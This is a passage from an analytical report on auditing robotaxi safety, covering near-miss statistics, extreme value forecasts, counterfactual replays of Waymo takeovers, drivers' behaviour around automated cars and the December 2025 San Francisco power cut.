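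Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) tested the triangle in *Heinrich Revisited*, using data on 27,466 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. Each additional near miss was associated with 8 percent higher odds of a fatal accident. But mines with more workers have more of both, and the figure fell to 2 percent after the researchers adjusted for hours worked. That was still statistically significant, while the adjusted effect of an injury that caused missed workdays was about 1 percent and could have been due to chance.

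The near misses and the deaths had different causes. Roof falls accounted for 73 percent of near misses but 9 percent of deaths. Powered haulage, which includes trucks and conveyors, accounted for 29 percent of deaths but only 0.4 percent of near misses. Reporting rules probably explain much of the difference, because mines must report some events, including certain roof falls, even if nobody is hurt. A regulator could still use near misses to decide which mines to inspect, but a manager who used them to decide what to fix would spend most of the budget on preventing roof falls, which caused few of the deaths.

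### Near-crashes in instrumented cars

The best-known on-road test of whether near misses predict crashes is *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010). It uses data from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, in which researchers fitted 100 commuters' cars around Washington with cameras, radar and motion sensors and recorded a year of ordinary driving. Software flagged hard braking, sharp swerves and short times to collision, and staff checked more than 110,000 of these flags against the video.

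The study recorded 69 crashes with complete data and 761 near-crashes. A near-crash was an event in which someone had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a collision. Almost any contact, however light, counted as a crash, and only 12 of the 69 were reported to the police.

In a regression across drivers, each additional near-crash was associated with a 23 percent higher expected number of crashes. This is useful evidence that near-crashes help identify risky drivers, but a driver's style, such as a habit of speeding, could cause both near-crashes and crashes.

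Guo and colleagues also found that crash and near-crash counts were very strongly related across weather, lighting and road conditions, with R-squared values of up to 0.99. These figures are less impressive than they look because most driving takes place in clear weather. Clear weather will therefore have the most crashes and near-crashes even if neither count is a good measure of danger per mile.

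The ratio between the counts is more informative, and it varied a great deal by type of conflict:

| Conflict | Near-crashes | Crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a vehicle in the next lane | 115 | 1 | 115 |
| With the vehicle ahead | 380 | 15 | 25 |
| With the vehicle behind | 70 | 12 | 6 |
| Single vehicle | 48 | 24 | 2 |
| With an object in the road | 6 | 9 | 0.7 |

Some of these counts are very small, but chance cannot plausibly explain the whole range. If a fleet had 50 single-vehicle near misses instead of 100 near misses with vehicles ahead, its total would halve, but at these ratios its expected crashes would rise from 4 to 25.

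Conflicts with a vehicle behind are the closest match to what happens when a robotaxi brakes for no reason. Even within that group, there were about 9 near misses per crash on straight, level roads and fewer than 2 on curves and hills. An auditor who counted 60 such near misses would forecast about 7 crashes with the first ratio and 38 with the second.

Slippery roads had a similar effect. Drivers closing on a vehicle ahead had 42 near-crashes per crash on dry roads but only about 7 on wet, snowy or icy ones. Braking that prevents a crash on dry asphalt may not prevent one on ice, so near-crash counts understate how dangerous ice is.

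Guo and colleagues measured this bias by estimating the effect of five risk factors twice, once from crashes alone and once with near-crashes added. Adding near-crashes lowered all five estimates. Slippery roads multiplied the odds of an event by 3.11 in the crash-only analysis and by 1.56 in the combined one, and the figure for drowsy drivers fell from 7.12 to 4.32. The 95 percent confidence interval for slippery roads also narrowed, from 1.81–5.33 to 1.28–1.90. The narrower interval excludes the crash-only estimate of 3.11, so the combined estimate was more precise but much less accurate.

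They treat the lower figures as conservative, since a hazard that shows up in the combined data is probably at least as bad as it looks. That is fair for finding hazards, but in a safety audit the same bias would make dangerous conditions look milder than they are.

### Hard braking and crash rates on the same roads

Phones and connected cars now supply far more data than 100 instrumented vehicles could. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), most of them from Google Research, compared hard braking recorded through Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many segments as crashes did, which is its main advantage for spotting dangerous roads early.

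Their model estimates a segment's crash rate per mile driven from its rate of hard braking, allowing for road type, ramps, lanes and curves. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithms are natural, a segment with ten times as much hard braking would have about 70 percent more crashes per mile in Virginia and about 5 percent more in California. Both results are statistically significant, but with so many segments, even a very small effect would be.

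The paper describes a freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area with more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average rate of hard braking on California freeways. Under the California coefficient, that much braking corresponds to only about 9 percent more crashes. In the same model, a ramp multiplies the expected crash rate by about 3.5, so a map of ramps would have been a better guide to the crash risk at this spot than the braking data. Li and colleagues suggest that traffic, road design and driving habits may explain the difference between the states, but whatever the reason, a company could not apply Virginia's figure in San Francisco.

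Most of the crashes also happened years before the hard braking, which Li and colleagues recorded in recent months. The study can therefore show that the same roads tend to have both, probably because of lasting features such as a short merge, but not that crashes increase after hard braking does. An auditor of robotaxis would need evidence of the latter, because the software changes while the roads stay the same.

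*Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) describes a narrower study with a stronger result. At eight intersections with traffic lights, hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line was strongly correlated with rear-end crashes over four and a half years. Eight sites is a small sample, but the study compared one kind of braking with the kind of crash it would be expected to precede.

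### Knipling's objection

In *Naturalistic Driving Events*, the truck-safety researcher Ronald Knipling argues that most near-miss data should not be used to draw conclusions about serious crashes. A crash is defined by its consequences, but a near miss is defined by whichever driver maneuvers researchers choose to include. When sensor thresholds determine a dataset's mix of hard braking, swerves and lane drifts, the dataset has no known relation to the crashes that hurt people. Among truck crashes reported to the police, the more serious injury and fatal crashes make up 11 percent but account for 80 to 90 percent of the harm.

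Knipling compared 915 recorded truck events, nearly all without a collision, with a national sample of injury and fatal truck crashes. The truck driver made no attempt to avoid a collision in 1.5 percent of the events but 44 percent of the crashes. The truck was closing on a vehicle ahead in 43 percent of the events but 12 percent of the crashes. A sleeping truck driver was the immediate cause of 0.1 percent of the events (one of the 915) but 3.8 percent of the crashes.

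Fatigue is the most worrying example because near misses can fall as the danger grows. Knipling cites a study of 3,270 truck events in which events were 1.9 times as likely when observers rated the driver as less fatigued. Another study found the fewest events just before dawn, when crashes caused by sleeping drivers peak. A driver who has fallen asleep doesn't brake hard, so a count based on braking may miss these cases.

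In the 100-Car data, drivers likewise reacted in 95 percent of near-crashes but only 66 percent of crashes. Guo and colleagues reply that this difference does not undermine near-crashes as evidence about risk, because risk factors are what start an event, and the driver's reaction only determines how it ends. Knipling is unconvinced, because drivers' failure to react well, or at all, is a large part of why crashes happen.

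They seem to be right about different quantities. Near-crashes can be good evidence of how often dangerous situations arise, which is closer to e, even if they provide little evidence of how often people fail to deal with those situations, which is 1 − c. Crashes depend on both. Knipling also makes the link between drivers' crashes and near-crashes look weaker than it is by reporting it as a correlation of 0.21. That number is the regression coefficient behind the 23 percent increase, which doesn't measure how strong the correlation is.

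One way to meet the objection is to grade near misses by severity, on the theory that the worst ones most resemble crashes. McClafferty and Walker (2024) explain in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* that near misses are harder to grade than crashes because they involve no injury or damage to assess and drivers often react more strongly than they need to. Their four-level scale uses relative speed, time to collision and the type of conflict, with some room for judgment.

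*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a larger American driving study and compared them with crashes and normal driving. It concluded that near-crashes are a valid substitute for crashes in studies of high- and moderate-severity events, but left extreme crashes to future work. It therefore only partly answers Knipling, whose main concern is extreme crashes.

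Another response is to drop the fixed ratio. *Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* uses an event's circumstances to estimate the chance that it becomes a crash, so the ratio can differ between icy and dry roads. Its predictions matched the observed crashes reasonably well, but the data included only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes, so the support is weak.

Knipling does accept some narrow uses of near misses, such as hard braking as a measure of the risk of forward collisions in traffic. This measure works well for drivers who brake hard behind a robotaxi that has stopped unexpectedly, since the crash they avoid is a rear-end collision. It is not suited to a robotaxi that drives into a construction zone, because the workers in danger may never make a maneuver that a sensor would flag.

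### Extrapolating from the worst near misses

Extreme value theory offers a way to forecast crashes without any crash data or a fixed ratio. Engineers have long used it to estimate the height of floods that nobody has yet seen, and AI researchers have applied it to rare failures of language models. For a single intersection, it works like this:

1. Divide the recording into equal blocks, such as hours.
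2. Find the lowest time to collision in each hour and put a minus sign in front of it. The most dangerous encounter now has the highest value, and a crash has the value 0.
3. Fit a generalized extreme value distribution to these hourly values.
4. Read off the probability that an hour's worst value reaches 0.
5. Multiply by the number of hours in a year.

The choice of distribution has a mathematical justification. Averages of many independent measurements tend toward a bell curve, and the maximum of many independent measurements similarly tends toward this family, under fairly general conditions. The distribution gives the probability that an hour's worst value is no higher than x as

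exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The location μ indicates where the hourly values are centered, and the scale σ indicates how widely they spread. The shape ξ determines how quickly the probability falls as values get more extreme. If ξ is negative, the values can never exceed μ − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero or positive, they have no upper limit, and a larger ξ makes extreme values more likely.

Setting x to 0 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability of a crash in any one hour:

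P(crash) = 1 − exp(−[1 − ξμ/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Suppose that μ is −1.5 seconds and σ is 0.3 seconds. The closest encounter then has a time to collision below 1.5 seconds in about 63 percent of hours. If ξ is −0.15, the expression in square brackets is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Raising 0.25 to the power 1/0.15, or 6.67, gives 0.000097, so the probability of a crash is about 1 in 10,300 per hour. That comes to 0.85 crashes over the 8,760 hours in a year.

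The forecast changes enormously if ξ is slightly different:

| Shape ξ | Hours in 100 with a time to collision below 1 second | Hours in 100 with one below 0.5 seconds | Forecast crashes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 12.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| −0.18 | 12.9 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| −0.15 | 13.7 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| −0.12 | 14.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| −0.10 | 14.9 | 1.7 | 8.6 |

If ξ were −0.10, the intersection would have ten times as many crashes as at −0.15. At −0.20 it would have none, because the hourly values could then approach their limit of exactly 0 but never pass it. Yet for all three values of ξ, an observer would expect an encounter below one second in about 12 to 15 of 100 hours, and a difference of two or three hours could easily be chance. With 100 hourly values, the standard error of ξ would be roughly 0.06. An estimate of −0.15 would therefore be consistent with anything from no crashes to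 about 11 a year, even without allowing for uncertainty in μ and σ.

Measurement errors have a similar effect. Salah and colleagues caution that sensor and tracking errors carry over into any risk estimate based on the data. If a camera system consistently underestimates time to collision by 0.1 seconds, μ rises from −1.5 to −1.4 and the forecast rises from 0.85 crashes a year to 2.9. An overestimate of the same size lowers μ to −1.6 and the forecast to 0.19.

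Instead of using hourly blocks, researchers can keep every event beyond some threshold. This uses more of the data, but the answer depends on where they set the threshold, and they have to avoid counting one dangerous moment several times. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) preferred blocks for that reason in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*. They applied the method to data from self-driving cars at 28 sites on Biscayne Boulevard in Miami, and let the distribution vary with conditions such as the vehicles' relative speed and distance.

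They also included close calls with curbs and medians, which most such studies leave out. This partly addresses Knipling's objection, since single-vehicle events made up about half of the 100-Car crashes but only 8 percent of the near-crashes.

For encounters between vehicles away from intersections, the Miami model scored 0.89 on a standard test of how well it ranks cases by risk, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A good ranking helps in choosing which sites to fix first. But if every forecast were ten times too high, the ranking and the score would be the same, so a high score does not rule out an error in the tail.

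### A forecast that assumes the same help

Even a model that fit the data perfectly would describe only traffic in which people react as they did during the recording, because the lowest time to collision in an encounter usually depends on when somebody braked and how hard. If drivers near a robotaxi become less attentive, the old forecast no longer applies, and near misses may give little warning of crashes.

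The 100-Car data give an idea of how little. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, Guo and colleagues had information on the driver's reaction in 14 crashes and 377 near-crashes. Drivers reacted in 382 of these 391 events and crashed in 5 of them. In the other 9 they did not react, and all 9 ended in a crash. (This is partly a matter of definition, because an event without an evasive maneuver would rarely qualify as a near-crash.)

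Suppose drivers failed to react twice as often, in 18 of the 391 events. If the crash rates with and without a reaction stayed the same, crashes would rise from 14 to about 23, while near-crashes would fall from 377 to about 368. Anyone tracking only near-crashes would see a slight improvement.

Extreme value theory does not remove this problem, because encounters in which nobody reacts may not belong to the same distribution as the rest. Suppose the recorded near misses at an intersection give a ξ of −0.20 and a forecast of no crashes. If 2,000 encounters a year need somebody to brake, and drivers fail to do so once in 1,000 times, the intersection will still average two crashes a year. A hundred hours of recording would contain about 23 such encounters and probably no failures to brake.

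Elayan and Kontar (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, note that researchers developed time to collision around the limits of human perception and reaction, so a short value need not indicate the same risk for an automated car that responds faster. One second may be comfortable if the robotaxi has to brake, but dangerous if the driver behind it does. A forecast that combines both kinds of encounter in one distribution could change just because the robotaxi's share of the braking had changed.

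An auditor could reduce the problem by measuring the danger when somebody begins to react, as the time-to-accident measure does, and separately estimating how often nobody reacts in time. The first number would depend more on the machine's errors, and the second more on the people around it. For either number, the auditor has to know who acted in each encounter and what would have happened if they had not.

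## How to tell who prevented the crash

An analyst can estimate who prevented a crash by replaying the encounter with one party's reaction removed.

### The situation, the reaction and the outcome

In *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, Davis, Hourdos and Xiong model how a driver's evasive action can prevent a crash. The background conditions u include the vehicles' speeds, the distance between them and the driver's reaction time. The evasive action x could be how hard the driver brakes. Together, u and x determine an outcome y, such as the distance left between the vehicles. A crash occurs if y falls below a critical value, such as zero.

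In their model, Davis and colleagues assume that a stronger reaction never causes a crash that a weaker one would have avoided. Every avoidable crash then has a weakest reaction that would prevent it, and they use the strength of that reaction to rank situations by severity. The ranking runs from situations where nobody has to react to those where no reaction is enough.

Suppose a robotaxi brakes to a stop at a rate a. It and the car behind were both traveling at speed v, with the second car h seconds back. The driver behind takes r seconds to react. In a simple stopping-distance model that Davis and colleagues use, that driver avoids a crash by braking at a rate of at least

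v² ÷ (2 × [v(h − r) + v²/2a])

At 15 meters per second (34 mph), this gives the following results:

| Robotaxi's braking (m/s²) | Gap to the car behind (seconds) | Driver's reaction time (seconds) | Braking the driver needs (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

If the robotaxi brakes twice as hard, the driver behind has to brake 1.7 times as hard. If that driver follows half a second closer, they have to brake even harder. A driver who takes two seconds to react would need to brake at 10 m/s², more than the 8 m/s² that nearly all cars can manage, so the crash would be unavoidable.

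For each level of severity, the chance of a crash is how often that level arises multiplied by how often the reaction falls short. Adding these up gives the overall chance of a crash. The formula h = e(1 − c) is the same calculation with a single level.

Davis and colleagues use one variable for evasive action. To separate a robotaxi's contribution from a human's, an analyst needs two variables, one for each party's reaction. The analyst can then remove each reaction in turn and check whether the vehicles would have collided.

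### Replaying a crossing

Suppose a recording shows that from 9.5 to 10.0 seconds, a robotaxi occupies the point where its path crosses that of a human driver on another road. The human is on course to reach that point at 9.9 seconds, but brakes and reaches it at 11.2, which is 1.2 seconds after the robotaxi leaves. This gap, called the post-encroachment time, makes the encounter look fairly mild.

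The human driver prevented the crash. If the driver had kept going, the two vehicles would have collided at 9.9 seconds, because the robotaxi was still in the way until 10.0 seconds. The robotaxi never changed its speed, so replaying its original path does not change the outcome.

Other encounters can have the same post-encroachment time and a different explanation:

| What happened | If only the human had not reacted | If only the robotaxi had not reacted | Who prevented the crash |
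|---|---|---|---|
| The robotaxi crosses from 9.5 to 10.0. The human brakes, arriving at 11.2 instead of 9.9. | Crash | 1.2-second gap | The human |
| The human crosses from 9.5 to 10.0. The robotaxi brakes, arriving at 11.2 instead of 9.9. | 1.2-second gap | Crash | The robotaxi |
| The robotaxi speeds up, leaving at 9.6 instead of 10.0. The human brakes, arriving at 10.8 instead of 9.9. | 0.3-second gap | 0.8-second gap | Either one alone would have |
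| The robotaxi was going to stand on the crossing from 9.5 until 12.0, but leaves at 10.0. The human brakes, arriving at 11.2 instead of 9.9. | Crash | Crash | Both together |

In all four cases, the vehicles would have collided if neither party had reacted. An auditor counting rescues by humans should include the case in which only the human reacted and the case that needed both reactions. The auditor should exclude the case in which either reaction was enough, because the robotaxi would have avoided that crash without help.

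Replaying a fixed path can still overstate the human's role. In the first encounter, the robotaxi may have kept its speed because the other car was already slowing down. If the human had not braked, the software might have done so. A company can check this by running the software again with a human driver who doesn't brake, instead of moving the robotaxi along its recorded path. Without access to the software, an outside auditor can establish only that the human had to brake given what the robotaxi did.

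The analyst also has to estimate the human's original course. A driver approaching a junction may have been about to slow down anyway, and the estimate becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends.

### Waymo's replay of takeovers

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest published example of such a replay. It is now mainly of historical interest because it tested the software Waymo used in 2019. That year, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with a trained operator in the driver's seat. The study also covers 65,000 miles driven without an operator, up to September 2020.

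Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise:

1. It started the simulated car with the position, speed and acceleration of the real one just before the takeover, then ran the same version of the software on the recorded sensor data.
2. It checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it did, Waymo replaced that person's recorded movements with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
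4. If the two still touched, Waymo estimated how severe the impact would have been.

The cars had 20 real contacts of any kind, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. The simulation predicted 27 more if the operators had not taken over, for a total of 47. In two of the real contacts, the operator took over and made the impact less severe but did not prevent it. Schwall and colleagues count those two as simulated contacts, at the higher severity the simulation predicted, so they report 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. They expected no injury in 30 of the 47, and none of the others would have been life-threatening.

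One of the 20 real contacts happened without an operator, so the cars with an operator had 19. If nobody had taken over, those cars would have had 46 contacts, and their rate would have been 7.5 per million miles instead of 3.1. The operators therefore prevented 27 contacts, or 59 percent. A company that published only the real contacts would have left out more than half of those its software would have had without the operators.

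Counting takeovers would have been far more misleading, because it would have overstated how many crashes the operators prevented. More than 99.9 percent of takeovers would have led to no contact even if the operator had not taken over, which implies at least 27,000 takeovers, or one every 226 miles. That total includes every time an operator switched off automated driving, for any reason. A raw count of remote interventions could mislead in the same way.

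The operators' success rate does not apply to ordinary people. Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them and monitored them for drowsiness, and their only task was to watch the car and the road. Schwall and colleagues expect the operators to avoid collisions better than someone driving normally.

### Removing one helper and keeping another

Waymo's simulation removes the operator but still relies on other road users to react. Schwall and colleagues describe a self-driving car that slows for a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If the software had stayed in control, the car would have slowed a lot, and the vehicle behind would have hit the car by keeping to its recorded path. The simulation therefore has the driver behind brake.

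Simulating a driver's reaction is a sensible way to predict what would probably have happened, but it hides whether the driver prevented a crash. If the simulated driver brakes in time, the result is "no contact", just as it would be on an empty road. The study does not report how many takeovers avoided contact in the simulation because the driver braked.

Each model of a road user also produces only one response to a given situation. Suppose 1,000 of the takeovers ended without contact only because the simulated driver braked, and one real driver in 100 would have been looking away. The simulation would have missed 10 contacts, in addition to the 27 it found. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some encounters without simulated contact could have been collisions if the other person had been distracted. They suggest simulating a range of responses in each replay.

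In one case they did assume that the other driver would not react. A car was coming toward the Waymo in the wrong lane late at night, and they judged its driver to be badly impaired or tired. In the simulation the Waymo braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Applying the same assumption to every takeover would produce too many simulated collisions, because drivers routinely slow a little for each other. But comparing the number of collisions in simulations with and without those reactions would still give an upper limit on how much the software depended on them.

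### Starting a conflict and resolving it

Knowing who prevented a crash does not show who created the danger. Nearly all of the 47 contacts involved a traffic violation or other mistake by another road user. In four of the simulated contacts, a driver tried to pass on the right while the Waymo was signaling and slowing for a right turn. The operators who prevented those four contacts compensated for both the other driver's mistake and the software's failure to cope with it.

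In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues distinguish the *initiator*, whose surprising action creates a conflict, from the *responder*, who has to react to it. People compensate for a robotaxi's error when the robotaxi is the initiator and somebody else prevents the crash. When a robotaxi brakes for a driver who has run a red light, it is compensating for a human's error.

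Scanlon and colleagues, who worked at Waymo, used reconstructions of fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. In an earlier study, they had replaced the drivers in these reconstructions with Waymo's software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it took the initiator's role and 82 percent when it took the responder's.

They then compared the software with a model of a sober driver who always watches the danger, a higher standard than real drivers meet. Both started from the speed and position the Waymo would have had, so the comparison tested only their reactions. In 16 conflicts that someone else had started, the software prevented 12 crashes and the model driver prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent, and the model driver reduced it by 84 percent. A difference of two crashes in 16 conflicts could easily be chance, but the study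 is reasonable evidence that Waymo's software can resolve many dangerous situations by itself.

The perfect score in the initiator's role is weaker evidence than it appears. The crashes began with human mistakes, such as running a red light, and a robotaxi passes by not making the same mistake. A set of human crashes cannot test for mistakes specific to robotaxis, such as stopping on a freeway because the route was wrong.

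Scanlon and colleagues define the initiator as the road user who does something surprising, regardless of legal fault, and their examples include stopping unexpectedly in the road. By that definition, the Waymo on US 101 started the conflict even if the police would blame the SUV driver. The definition also fits the Waymo in three of the 47 contacts in the 2020 study. In those three, a pedestrian or cyclist touched the side of a stationary Waymo, and Schwall and colleagues note that the car had just stopped in a way the other person may not have expected.

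Surprise is hard to measure consistently, so an auditor might prefer a formal duty of care. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model from 2017. As Scanlon and colleagues describe it, the model sets limits that a vehicle must respect to avoid situations where a collision is unavoidable. Software could check which party broke its limits first and automatically label that party the initiator, so nobody would have to rely on a company's account of the crash.

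Such rules could understate how often people compensate for robotaxis. If a rule requires drivers to leave enough room for the car in front to brake hard, the driver following one second behind in the earlier example has probably broken it. A robotaxi that brakes for something that isn't there may not have broken any distance rule. An auditor would also need a rule against unnecessary braking, or would need to record surprise and breach of duty separately.

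### How people drive around automated cars

People may behave differently near a robotaxi, which would change how reliably they make up for its errors. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier studies of how closely people follow automated cars. Several studies that used recordings from real traffic, and a field experiment with an automated Chevrolet Bolt, found that drivers leave shorter gaps behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones. Another field experiment found this only among drivers who trusted the technology. The review gives no sample sizes for these studies.

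If drivers do follow more closely, they have less room to recover when the robotaxi brakes suddenly. In the earlier example, cutting the gap from 1.5 seconds to 1.0 raised the braking needed from 4.3 to 6.0 m/s². But Rahmani and colleagues also cite research that suggests other explanations for the shorter gaps. Automated cars drive differently from people, so the traffic around them may produce shorter gaps even if drivers treat them like any other car. The automated car's sensors may also bias the measurements.

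Rahmani and colleagues then examined junctions where every approach has a stop sign, using recordings from cars operated by Waymo and Lyft. They found 2,609 encounters in which two vehicles crossed paths or merged. A human driver followed an automated car through the junction in 497 of them, and an automated car followed a human in 473. The other 1,639 involved two human drivers.

For each encounter, they calculated the hardest braking that the second vehicle would have needed as it approached. The averages, in m/s², were:

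| Company and maneuver | Human after human | Human after automated car | Automated car after human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, crossing | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Waymo, merging | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Lyft, crossing | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Lyft, merging | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

Human drivers who went second needed 30 to 53 percent more braking when the first car was automated than when a human drove it. The increase was statistically significant in all four rows on a test that compares ranks, and in all but Waymo merging on a test that compares averages.

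Rahmani and colleagues suggest that drivers slowed down late because they were unsure whether the automated car would go or wait, which would mean they were compensating for its confusing behavior. That may be right, but drivers might also have approached faster because they trusted the car to clear the junction, in which case they were taking advantage of its predictable behavior.

The averages are also far below the 4 m/s² of normal braking, so they describe routine encounters. They provide little information about emergencies, partly because the researchers smoothed out speed changes that lasted less than about two seconds.

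In the same data, automated cars left more room when they went second. A Waymo reached the point where paths crossed an average of 5.3 seconds after a human driver had cleared it, significantly longer than the 4.1 seconds between two human drivers. When a human driver went second, after a Waymo, the gap was 3.8 seconds, which was not significantly different from the gap between two humans.

Other drivers often pulled ahead of a Lyft car that had been on course to arrive before them, while Waymo's cars negotiated who went first much as people do. Evidence about how people treat one company's cars may therefore not apply to another's.

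Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, describe a more controlled experiment. Twenty people drove in pairs in a virtual-reality simulator, where one car had to merge in front of or behind another. Each person drove 40 trials, half with the other participant and half with an automated car. The researchers told participants that the other driver was always human.

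Participants looked at the automated car for significantly longer than at the human-driven car, whether they were merging or already on the highway. When merging, they went in front of the automated car significantly less often. There were 11 collisions in 400 trials with the automated car and 3 in 400 with the human-driven car, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The experiment shows that people may give extra attention to an unfamiliar car without being told that it is automated. There was no sign that this made collisions less likely than with a human driver, although 14 collisions are too few to conclude much. The automated car used a controller from academic research, whose driving some participants found abrupt or hard to interpret, and most participants were students or researchers at a technical university. Drivers in San Francisco, who see Waymos every day, may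 well react differently.

### Tests in which the other car does not react

Another way to separate the two contributions is to control what the other party does. In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan and elsewhere published a pair of tests for automated cars that differ on this point. They explain the method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*.

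The first, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving exam, with fixed situations for each skill. In one, another vehicle cuts in front of the automated car. Once the other vehicle starts to move sideways, it holds its speed and does not react to the automated car, so if the two don't collide, the automated car prevented the crash. The test leaves out situations in which no car could avoid a crash.

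The second, the Driving Intelligence Test, puts the automated car in simulated traffic that does react to it. The simulated drivers also make mistakes, sometimes briefly ignoring a nearby vehicle. Crashes would be too rare to study if dangerous maneuvers happened at realistic rates, so the simulation makes these maneuvers more common and corrects for this afterwards. If it makes a maneuver 100 times as likely, for instance, a crash that follows counts as one hundredth of a crash.

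*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in 783 simulated exam cases, each run three times. A single collision meant failing a skill, and Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. It hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79 percent of runs and collided with a left-turning car in 56 percent.

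In the simulated traffic, Autoware had 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. These crashes happened despite any help from the surrounding drivers. The researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of other vehicles, so the failures came from its decisions, not its sensors.

The exam can also miss errors that people would have to deal with. Autoware passed the cut-in test without a collision, but Liu and colleagues judged that it overreacted in 81 percent of the runs. No car was following Autoware in that test. On a real road, a driver behind it might have had to brake hard to avoid hitting it.

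The team also tested a Tesla on a track, using robotic platforms that carried a dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla avoided a collision in all ten cases. Even if the ten were a random sample, this result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26 percent.

The simulated traffic could be adapted to measure compensation directly. A tester could run the same trips twice, once as designed and once with the surrounding drivers unable to brake hard or swerve for the automated car. The extra crashes in the second run would be those that other drivers had prevented in the first. The drivers would still need to be able to slow gently, because otherwise ordinary merging would cause collisions unrelated to the car's safety. The accuracy of the result would depend on how realistically the simulated drivers behaved, and Liu and colleagues describe simulating realistic human behavior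 over long periods as an unsolved problem.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures what share of conflicts other people resolve for robotaxis and what share they resolve for human-driven cars. Comparing the two would help a lot in determining whether a robotaxi's good record reflects a safe machine or people compensating for its errors.

If Waymo's cars made dangerous errors as often as human drivers do, the company's low crash rate would mean that other people failed to prevent the resulting crashes less than a third as often as they do with human drivers. The studies of how people behave around automated cars don't show a difference nearly that large, but none was designed to detect one.

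*New Traffic Conflict Measure Based on a Potential Outcome Model* (2019) proposes the closest existing measure. It divides drivers in dangerous encounters into four groups: those who would be safe whether or not they reacted, those who would be safe only if they reacted, those who would crash either way, and those who would crash only if they reacted. The measure is the share of the second group who react and so avoid the crash, which amounts to a catch rate for one driver.

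Nobody can observe the same driver both reacting and failing to react in the same conflict, so researchers need further assumptions to decide which drivers belong in which group. The measure also treats the other party's behavior as part of the circumstances. To compare robotaxis with human drivers, a researcher would have to calculate the measure separately for conflicts started by robotaxis and those started by human drivers.

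Robotaxi companies probably have the data to do this. Their cars' sensors also record encounters between human drivers, which is how Rahmani and colleagues obtained their 1,639 examples, so a company could replay both those conflicts and the ones involving its own cars using the same model of human reactions. These recordings cover only traffic near a robotaxi, which may not be typical, but they would accumulate quickly. At its mileage in the first half of 2026, Waymo's fleet would make about 55 dangerous errors a day even if it made only one per 10,000 miles.

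## What happens when people are overloaded, inattentive or absent

Robotaxi companies don't publish how often people rescue their cars, but the effects sometimes become visible when that help shrinks because requests pile up, a supervisor looks away, or an employer cuts the jobs. Such an episode is a withdrawal test, a planned or accidental reduction in human help that shows how a system performs with less of it. Ideally, nothing else would change during the test and somebody would count the results. Real episodes are less controlled, so what they can prove depends on what else changed at the time.

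### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It doesn't say how many of those crossings needed confirmation, so the figure can't show how the software would have performed alone.

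According to the timeline in Waymo's (2026) filing with state regulators, some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars sat at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that the total includes cars held up by ordinary traffic, but it gave no figure for a normal Saturday, which would have helped show how many of the stops were due to traffic.

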